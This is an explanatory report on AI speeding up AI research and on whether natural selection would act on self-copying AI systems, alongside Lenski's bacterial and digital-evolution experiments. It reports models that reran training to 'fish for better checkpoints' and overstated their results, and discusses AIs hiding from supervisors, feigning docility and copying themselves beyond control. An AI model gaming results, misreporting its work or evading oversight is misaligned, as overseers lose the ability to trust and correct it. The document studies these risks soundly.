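METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test of the feedback loop. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It measured progress with an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's best estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

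The acceleration in test scores is better established than its cause. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but outsiders cannot check its reasons. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

A single change of speed also doesn't prove that the loop has passed the threshold. Two straight lines, one twice as steep as the other, are equally consistent with a lasting one-off improvement and the start of an explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That makes an explosion more plausible, but confirming it would take several more measurements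 of the speed.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, argues that doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling the work of researchers, because progress also depends on computing power and AI has to make up the whole difference through research. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff put the figure at about 12, but self-reports are weak support, since programmers in a 2025 METR experiment believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Her calculation also depends on the square-root model, and if computing power limits research less than she assumes, a smaller increase in labour would explain the same result.

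### Asking AI to invent a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models can carry out a complete research project without people (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and no internet access.

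Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if its slower training is ignored, apparently by adapting older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups overstated how successful and original the results were. Newer models that had probably read the human paper during training did better, but still did not match the human method.

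The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a published success, and human researchers abandon many ideas for each one that works. A test of one method is also weak evidence about AI research as a whole. But even the models that already had the answer failed, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as thinking of them.

These results are compatible with a doubling of speed at Anthropic, because people there can choose the questions and discard bad results while AI does much of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes this division of labour. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention, and warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

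### Forecasts for 2027

METR's study strongly influenced the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research runs away during that year. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

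The group got July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in models' research judgement in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending the speed-ups that Anthropic staff reported. It also ran its own mathematical model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is how it interpreted METR's result. In half of those runs, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027.

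These methods agree fairly well, but most of them draw on evidence from one company, so an error in that evidence could shift several dates at once. The group had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent, even under its most aggressive assumptions. The surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to doubt the model now used to estimate the dates.

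In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. They had overestimated the speed of progress, but came much closer than forecasters who expected little to happen.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some heads of AI companies go further than the forecasters. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He meant a gradual process in which AI helps people build better AI, and called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Clark made the same claim in a more anxious tone in his speech to the International Monetary Fund.

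Anthropic was more cautious with investors. In its filing for a sale of shares, which Cotra quotes, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Companies have legal reasons to disclose possible risks in such filings, so the statement is not an admission that an explosion is under way. Outsiders could test whether Anthropic has met the threshold if they had the data.

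If a singularity means that AI noticeably speeds up AI research, the evidence from Anthropic suggests that one has begun. If it means an explosion in Chalmers's sense, nobody has yet shown that each generation of AI improves the next by as much as it improved on the last. If it means the end of human affairs as we know them, it has not happened.

### What an explosion would mean for evolution

If several laboratories had measured the loop by 2028 and found it well above the threshold, that would be strong evidence that machines were replacing biology as the main source of new complexity. Natural selection would still continue. Bacteria would still become resistant to antibiotics, and people would still have children with different genes. Whether selection would also act on the machines is a separate question, because Good's explosion requires only machines that can design better ones.

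It also would not mean that evolution had reached a goal. Chalmers's argument from evolution requires only that a blind process once produced human intelligence, which it could do without aiming to. Machines that design their successors may well have aims, but those aims, whether the machines' own or their builders', could not have guided the preceding three and a half billion years of evolution.

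## Whether natural selection would continue among machines

Natural selection could not act on a single machine that kept rewriting itself, because it would have no rivals and no offspring. But many machines that copied themselves with heritable differences would form a Darwinian population, like bacteria in a flask, even if no living cells remained.

Variation is the condition most in doubt, because computers copy software so accurately. But engineers could introduce variation, as could machines that edit their successors or learn from experience. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could also pass on traits they acquired during use. For example, a program that found a better way to attract customers could transfer the method to a thousand copies the same day.

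### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks where such a process might lead. He disputes the common assumption that evolution will go on producing more complex, intelligent and worthwhile beings because it has done so until now. He calls this the Panglossian view, after Voltaire's optimist Dr Pangloss. He argues that our past would look encouraging to us even if most such histories ended badly, a point that also weakens Chalmers's argument from evolution. He adds that complexity and intelligence could keep increasing while everything we value disappeared, and he describes two ways this could happen.

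Both scenarios assume that engineers can run human minds as software. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, these minds hand over parts of their thinking to specialised programs. A mind might buy modules for arithmetic, negotiation and then planning, because each does the work better and more cheaply than its own faculties. Modules that share a standard format also work well together, so a mind that keeps its own way of thinking falls further behind. If consciousness is not needed for any of this work, competition could remove it, leaving an economy that still produces remarkable things but has no conscious beings to enjoy them.

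In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life good. According to one theory, singing, joking and dancing evolved partly as displays, like the peacock's tail. They are hard to do well, so they show health and intelligence. Digital minds could prove their abilities with fewer resources, for instance by letting a partner test them directly. A mind that spent its time on music would then be wasting resources, and minds that did only repetitive work would multiply faster.

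Bostrom calls agents who keep such pursuits "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Even a small handicap would eventually greatly reduce their share of wealth. Suppose workers reinvest all their income and their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while an equally rich group of hobbyists spends a tenth of its income on pleasure and its wealth grows by 9 per cent. The hobbyists' share falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent after a century and to 1 per cent after five centuries. But Bostrom recognises that a falling share is different from extinction, and the hobbyists' wealth still grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century. They are in danger only once unclaimed resources run out, or if the workers can take the hobbyists' property.

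### Control by a single authority

The hobbyists could agree never to create minds that only work, but a single defector could defeat the agreement because its descendants would multiply. A state could instead tax the workers and subsidise the hobbyists, but it would fall behind states that did not. Bostrom concludes that, under these conditions, only a "singleton" could halt or steer the process. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can enforce its decisions and prevent challenges to its position. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. It could use taxes, subsidies and laws to change which traits help an agent to multiply.

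The conclusion that only a singleton could control selection is less drastic than it sounds, because Bostrom's definition is so broad that a treaty with reliable inspections might qualify. Almost any arrangement able to control selection everywhere would count as a singleton, so the claim is close to being true by definition. The practical difficulty, which Vinge raised about automation, is that each rival gains by breaking the rules first. An authority strong enough to prevent this would also be hard to remove if it governed badly.

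If competition among digital minds continued, selection would continue too, and might run faster than before. Biology would no longer be the main source of new complexity, so in that sense evolution's biological period would be over. The claim that evolution has a worthwhile goal would look much weaker, because a process that discards consciousness once it becomes a disadvantage would not lead to Kurzweil's awakened universe. Nobody today could describe the machines of a distant century, but anyone could still predict that traits which help a machine get copied will become more common.

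A singleton could end selection in Lewontin's sense by forbidding reproduction or making every mind alike. If it only chose which minds could multiply, it would be acting as a breeder, and selection would continue.

### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Bostrom wrote about minds that do not yet exist, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied similar reasoning to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If so, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

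"Selfish" here covers any trait that spreads an AI's influence at the expense of humans. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems. If those systems happen to be harder for people to understand, the AI counts as selfish even without any ill will, because humans lose some control.

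Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems. Companies will give their systems different goals and limits, which provides variation. According to Hendrycks's slides for *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), systems retain traits from earlier ones when developers copy a model, modify it, or reuse its design and training data, and AI systems can also learn by imitating one another. Finally, users adopt some systems more than others.

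To show why selfishness would spread, Hendrycks imagines a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has more options than a law-abiding one, so it gets better results on average. Supervisors check the system's work at first, but after months without a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. They give it vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Rival companies have to do the same or lose business. Hendrycks therefore thinks it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because less altruistic systems would outcompete those.

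Animals sometimes evolve to help one another, especially when they are relatives or can expect something in return. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms may fail between humans and advanced AI, because an AI is not related to us and one that surpassed us at everything might gain little from our help.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments, although he could have used many formal models from biology and economics. The complaint is fair, because his conclusion depends on quantities. Suppose an AI earns $10,000 each time it breaks a rule unnoticed, and costs its owner $1 million each time someone notices. Breaking the rule is profitable only if people notice fewer than about one violation in a hundred. At higher detection rates, competition would favour honest systems instead. Hendrycks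 acknowledges that unscrupulous agents take the risk if the fines are smaller than the profits, but he does not estimate how often they will be.

He also argues that selection among machines would be very fast, because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime and the number of generations is what matters. But a generation contributes to selection only if something in it affects which variants get copied. If customers choose among programs, selection can happen only as fast as they try them, even if the programs are copied a thousand times a minute. Selection could run at the speed of the hardware only where machines compete directly for something like computing power.

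### AI as a domestic animal

In their 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they consider those conditions too weak to support a prediction of selfishness. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development differs from typical biological evolution along three of these dimensions.

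| Dimension | Typical biological evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| What guides selection | Nothing with foresight | People with goals |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important, and they compare AI to a domestic animal. In biology, the usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this test, the AI systems of 2025 were domesticated, because companies decided which models to develop and release. For example, OpenAI developed GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4, which did not reproduce by competing with other models in the wild.

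Breeders can select for the opposite of selfishness. Many dogs are gentle and obedient because, for generations, people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI undergoes selection, but then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of blind selection. This is a serious gap in his argument, although it does not show that AI will be safe. They point out that people also breed fighting dogs, and that an army might select AI for its ability to kill.

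Competition between companies could still produce something that no company wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to costly settlements and contributed to its bankruptcy. The comparison has limits, because an air crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI might harm people who never bought it, in ways that take years to notice. Boudry and Friederich do concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well.

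An intelligent AI might also pretend to be docile so that its developers would keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument presupposes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They are right about deliberate pretence, but deception can evolve without anyone intending it. Some barnyard grass has come to look like rice because farmers pulled up the weeds they could recognise. If developers discard only the models that visibly misbehave, they too may favour misbehaviour that is hard to see. Developers have a better chance than farmers of stopping the process, because they choose which models to copy, whereas farmers do not plant the weeds. That chance depends on how well developers can use tests to distinguish harmless models from those that only look harmless.

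### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. In what they call "breeder" conditions, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, whereas in "ecosystem" conditions, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has even among very simple programs in digital experiments.

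They do not find the comparison with domestic animals reassuring. Farmers selected cattle for milk and wheat for larger grains, traits that do not help a cow or a plant escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the paper, answers that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An AI that writes software and operates computers could use greater ability to evade its supervisors, if it had any tendency to do so. Boudry is right that ability alone does not create that tendency, but his example does not show that people could keep control of a very able system that had it.

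Müller and colleagues also argue that imperfect control makes escape more likely over time. Suppose a million unwanted copies of a program are running, and one in a thousand has a heritable trait that hides it completely. Each clean-up removes 99 per cent of the visible copies. The hidden ones make up 9 per cent of the remaining copies after the first clean-up and 91 per cent after the second. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. The HUN-REN Centre reports that the team therefore wants human control of AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete.

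A system could become dangerous in this way without being very intelligent. The rabies virus manipulates the animals it infects although it has no brain. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier discussion of evolving machines, likewise argued that robots might do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence. In most forecasts of the singularity, by contrast, machines become alarming only when they match or surpass people.

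Another objection is that developers are not the only breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developers have published it, so a company that selects for docility cannot control what others select for. Users may prefer a version that evades filters, and social media platforms may favour one that holds people's attention. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the many breeds of dog, and he suggests that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one dangerous direction.

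He is right that choices by many people are not blind selection, but such choices can have results that none of them wanted. Bulldog owners liked flat faces, and the dogs now have trouble breathing. Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's term for this, "unconscious selection", in which people choose animals without planning the future of the breed. If people choose AI systems one at a time for convenience, dependence on AI can grow even if nobody wants it.

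Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a new major transition, a "Life 2.0". Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) agrees that AI systems are becoming larger and more complex and are starting to work in teams, as living things did in earlier transitions. But similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence that a major transition has begun. An entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as a major transition, and so might a union of humans and machines that reproduced as one unit.

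### How near uncontrolled reproduction is

Boudry then sent *PNAS* a shorter version of his reply, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*, and the journal published it in 2026 as *Domesticated, not feral*. By then the two sides agreed on a good deal. Both hold that natural selection can act on software, that breeding differs fundamentally from uncontrolled evolution, and that AI systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Both also want rules to prevent such reproduction. Boudry would probably ban self-replicating agents outright, and he finds it plausible that some will eventually get loose, by accident or by deliberate release.

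They mainly dispute how near that is. One test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see such methods as moving closer to ecosystem conditions. Boudry points out that success depends on programming tests that people chose, so people still decide what counts as fit. His reading of this example is better, since the agents can multiply only by doing well on those tests. But ecosystem conditions could also arise without such experiments, if an ordinary AI system learns to copy itself.

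Müller and colleagues rely on that possibility in their reply of July 2026. The cases they cite, in which AI systems copied themselves unprompted, make uncontrolled reproduction more plausible. But for a population to evolve, the copies would also have to keep obtaining computing power, avoid removal, and differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Nobody has shown AI systems doing all this outside human control, so the evidence favours Boudry's description of the present. It is a weaker guide to the next few years, because developers are trying to improve the abilities a system would need.

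The reply adds that even breeding could go wrong. As systems become more complex, developers increasingly have to judge them by their behaviour, and tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. This argument does not depend on how near ecosystem conditions are. Boudry's comparison with dogs does not answer it, because a breeder who has watched a dog for years may still not know how it would react to something it has never met.

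The two sides also argued over the phrase "Wuhan moment", which Müller and colleagues had used to warn of an outbreak of evolvable AI comparable to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that the comparison was about regulation, because scientists already knew how such a virus could reach people and stricter rules could have limited those routes.

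Müller and colleagues also cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go much further, arguing that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The Declaration does not require this, since it refers to cost-effective measures. The principle supports inexpensive limits on self-copying even if Boudry is right about the timing, but it can't be used to determine who is right.

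Boudry also expects less harm if some systems do escape. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without destroying civilisation. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could hunt the escaped ones. A reader of his post suggested that escaped AI would keep much of its bred docility, as feral dogs do. Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception among predators, having driven several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. That would be an advantage as long as the domesticated AI still obeyed us and was at least as capable as the systems it was hunting.

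### Measurable thresholds

A dispute about nearness would be easier to settle if the two sides agreed on what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to assess an AI system together with the tools and services around it. They want assessors to look for five properties:

1. The system can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
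2. Its memories, instructions, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
4. Rewards, market success, survival or the evasion of controls favour some variants over others.
5. It can act on the world, for example through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

The first four correspond closely to the conditions for natural selection, and the fifth determines how far the system could spread or how much damage it could do. Rana and Singh summarise the test as "Can this system become a lineage?" They want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memories and merged models. They would also bar systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require developers to test in advance that they can shut each system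 down.

As evidence of urgency, they cite an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory while running. That agent meets the conditions for persistence and variation, but a single agent that changes is learning, as a person does. The checklist helps distinguish this from selection, which would begin only if copies with different memories competed and some left more copies than others.

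The list is less complete as a set of thresholds, because Rana and Singh do not specify how much variation or persistence is too much, and most of their limits are simple prohibitions. Those limits would also constrain companies that submit to audits more than a hobbyist who modifies a published model at home. Still, the list would let Boudry and his opponents make testable predictions. If assessors repeatedly found systems with all five properties outside human control, Boudry could no longer call AI domesticated.

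### Blind selection and planned selection

In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, a biologist recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The biologist answered that this could not happen unless computers learned to replicate entirely without human help and kept getting better at it. This requirement is reasonable for blind evolution among machines but too strict for succession in general. In Butler's letter and Hendrycks's story, people keep building the machines that displace them because each person or company gains by doing so.

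Boudry and Friederich end their paper by suggesting that the age of blind natural selection may be "drawing to a close". Humans and their livestock already make up 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, and people control much of the breeding. If human intelligence has already replaced this much natural selection, they expect greater intelligence to replace more of it. Superintelligent machines would have no reason to leave their own development to trial and error when they could design it.

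This is the debate's most direct argument that selection itself might end, though Boudry and Friederich call it tentative and speculative. The figure for mammals makes human control over breeding look wider than it is, because mammals make up well under a thousandth of the mass of living things. Bacteria alone outweigh them hundreds of times over, and nobody controls how most bacteria reproduce.

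Whether natural selection would continue among machines depends on how many independent designers there are. One superintelligent machine could plan its own development, and so could a group that enforced its agreements. Rival machines could each design their successors well and still have no control over whose successors spread. Variation would then come from deliberate design, but the designs that obtained the most computing power would become the most common, whether or not any designer wanted this.

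## Experiments on whether evolution runs out of improvements

A population could become so well suited to its surroundings that no new mutation would help it. Selection would still remove harmful mutations, but nothing new would spread, and evolution would stop even without a singleton. Many biologists thought this happens fairly quickly in constant surroundings. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, called such a plateau the most consistent result of more than two decades of laboratory evolution. The best-known of these experiments has since produced a different result.

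### Lenski's twelve flasks

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical ancestors. He wanted to know whether evolution repeats itself, according to *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (Mauger, 2025). Every day a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which amounts to about 6.6 generations a day, or 2,400 a year. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025.

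Every 500 generations the team freezes samples, and the bacteria revive when thawed. Researchers can therefore make an ancestor compete with its descendants in one flask. They count both types at the start and the end, then calculate the descendants' fitness by dividing the descendants' growth rate by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means the descendants double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

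### One curve with a ceiling and one without

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the populations' average fitness over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations, where *w* is fitness and *t* is time in generations:

Ceiling: *w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

Power law: *w* = (1 + 0.00515*t*)^0.095

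Biologists call the first curve hyperbolic, but it levels off, unlike the hyperbolic growth in von Foerster's formula. It reaches half its total gain in 4,431 generations and never passes 1.70. The power law also slows down but has no upper limit. Once *t* is large, each doubling of the elapsed time raises fitness by about 7 per cent.

| Generations | Fitness with a ceiling | Fitness under the power law |
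|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The curves nearly coincide at 20,000 generations, so both fit the early data well. To choose between them, the team fitted each curve to the early generations only and tested how well it predicted the later gains. The ceiling curve always underestimated those gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

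For the 2015 paper, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, because the usual method of measuring fitness no longer worked for the other three. Average fitness rose by 2.7 per cent between generations 50,000 and 60,000, whereas the power law had predicted 1.7 per cent and the ceiling curve 0.5 per cent. Data from those generations had not been used to fit either curve. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the normal rate, which tends to speed up improvement. They do not explain the result, because the other six gained 4.7 per cent on average from generation 40,000 to 60,000, compared with 1.3 per cent under the ceiling curve.

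The power law also predicted slightly too little improvement. The equation has no upper limit, but no experiment can run long enough to confirm that fitness has none. A ceiling at a fitness of 2.0 would be hard to rule out today, because even the power law predicts that fitness will not reach that level for another 85 years of daily transfers.

The newest analysis, Fink and Manhart's *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (2026), tests whether the trend depends on how biologists define fitness. It recalculates fitness in Lenski's data per daily growth cycle instead of per generation. The long-term rise was the same, but the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point. The claim that fitness keeps rising is therefore more secure than any claim about which population is fittest.

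*The stagnation paradox* points out that fitness measures success against a rival in the same flask. Bacteria with higher fitness may therefore not be better in other ways. When the evolved bacteria grow alone, they produce fewer but larger cells than their ancestor does.

These results are a problem for Kurzweil as well as for those who expect a plateau. His law says that evolutionary processes speed up exponentially, but in Lenski's flasks each further gain of 7 per cent takes about as long as all the evolution before it. Kurzweil could reply that growth resumes when a new method replaces an exhausted one, and that a flask of sugar water offers few new methods. The bacteria in one flask did evolve a new method, however.

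### How one improvement opens the way to others

The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which helps the bacteria obtain iron, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it in these conditions. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began eating it and became so numerous that the flask looked cloudier. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from frozen samples. They reported in 2008 that the ability evolved again in a few cases, but only from samples taken after about 20,000 generations. Earlier mutations had apparently made it possible.

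The twelve populations resemble one another in many smaller ways. For example, all of them at first evolved larger cells and started growing sooner after each transfer. But only one evolved the most striking new ability, so identical beginnings and surroundings did not make it inevitable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that evolution follows a main line towards a goal, since a supporter could say that the other eleven need more time.

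In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues examined the supply of improvements directly by inserting pieces of DNA into most of the genes of ancestral and evolved bacteria and measuring how each insertion affected growth. The share of clearly helpful insertions fell from 0.9 per cent in the ancestors to 0.5 per cent after 50,000 generations, which helps explain the slowdown. But the insertions that helped the evolved bacteria were different from those that helped the ancestors. Each change alters which further changes would help, so evolution is not using up a fixed stock of improvements. The method mostly disables genes, so it misses many subtler mutations.

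New surroundings can speed evolution up again. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* describes an experiment in which bacteria grew for 1,000 generations in flasks where nitrogen was scarce instead of carbon. Their fitness rose by 56 per cent, a gain that took Lenski's populations at least 20,000 generations. Bacteria that spent the same 1,000 generations in Lenski's usual conditions showed no significant gain.

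Even in Lenski's flasks, conditions are not quite constant, because the bacteria are part of one another's environment. Several branches often coexisted for long periods, although he had expected each successful mutant to drive its competitors extinct. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* offers a likely reason. When the ancestor competed against strains with early mutations from the experiment, a mutation's advantage depended on how common it already was.

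### Parasites and stepping stones in computers

The biologist John Maynard Smith observed in 1992 that "we have been able to study only one evolving system", life on Earth. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) quotes his conclusion that anyone who wants general laws of evolution must study artificial systems.

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first, Tierra, around 1990. It is a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. Programs of only 45 instructions soon evolved that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. These parasites, which Ray had not planned, are an early example of the cheating that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn of.

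In a similar system called Avida, programs earn extra processor time by doing calculations. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and two colleagues used it to study how a complex ability evolves. The hardest task was to compare two binary numbers and mark every position where they agree. The shortest program the team knew of that could do this had 19 instructions. The ability evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler calculations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the hardest task did. Some of the mutations that led to the ability were harmful when they first appeared.

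This is good evidence that small steps can lead to a complex ability. But the researchers decided which steps to reward, so the experiment does not show that natural selection rewards a similar series of steps towards intelligence.

Wiser (2015), in a thesis supervised by Lenski, found that fitness in Avida follows the same kind of power law as in the bacteria. Fitness gains that slow without reaching a visible limit may therefore be common. The causes could still differ, because *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that many different models produce a slowing curve.

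### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether such a program would arise by itself. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. Only about ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. A running program could change any part of the joined string, so one that happened to copy its own characters could write itself over its neighbour.

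Nothing in the soup rewards copying, but stable self-copying programs appeared in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They have not appeared in another language, SUBLEQ, although people can write them in it. The shortest self-copying programs in SUBLEQ are considerably longer than those in the other languages.

The 2024 paper attributed most of these appearances to programs modifying themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same Google researchers, tested this with a detector that recognises a self-copying program before it spreads.

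| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5 million |
| Completely random strings | 29 million |
| Random strings with about half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a character that helps align the copy | 94,000 |

With a well-chosen mixture of characters, chance alone produces a self-copying program sooner than the soup does, but the program can spread only through interaction. Together, the two papers show that natural selection can begin in software without anyone designing the first self-copying program.

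Random search can find a self-copying program here because the necessary code is very short. If three more characters had to be exactly right, the search would take about 17 million times as long, since each character has 256 possible values. A large AI system is therefore very unlikely to arise this way.

### Why most digital worlds stop producing novelty

Researchers call evolution open-ended if it never stops producing new kinds of things, and life on Earth has not stopped doing so yet. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the study of open-ended evolution began as an attempt to reproduce this in computers. Most digital worlds have failed, producing some early surprises, such as the parasites in Tierra, and then only variations on them.

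In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard proposed a test for open-ended evolution that counts the new components that keep appearing and persisting under selection. Novelty kept growing in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they examined. Alastair Channon later reported that his system, Geb, passed the test. But some very simple models pass it too, so researchers also disagree about how to recognise open-ended evolution.

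One proposed explanation for the stalling is that the simulations are too small. A digital soup with a hundred thousand short programs is tiny compared with a single flask of bacteria. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a larger simulation would not stall.

Others attribute the stall to fixed rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that every program in *Computational Life* runs on the same fixed interpreter, the software that determines what each character does. Evolution can change the programs but not the instructions' effects. But the laws of chemistry are also fixed, and life has not stalled. A better version of this explanation is that a language with ten instructions allows far fewer kinds of structure than chemistry does.

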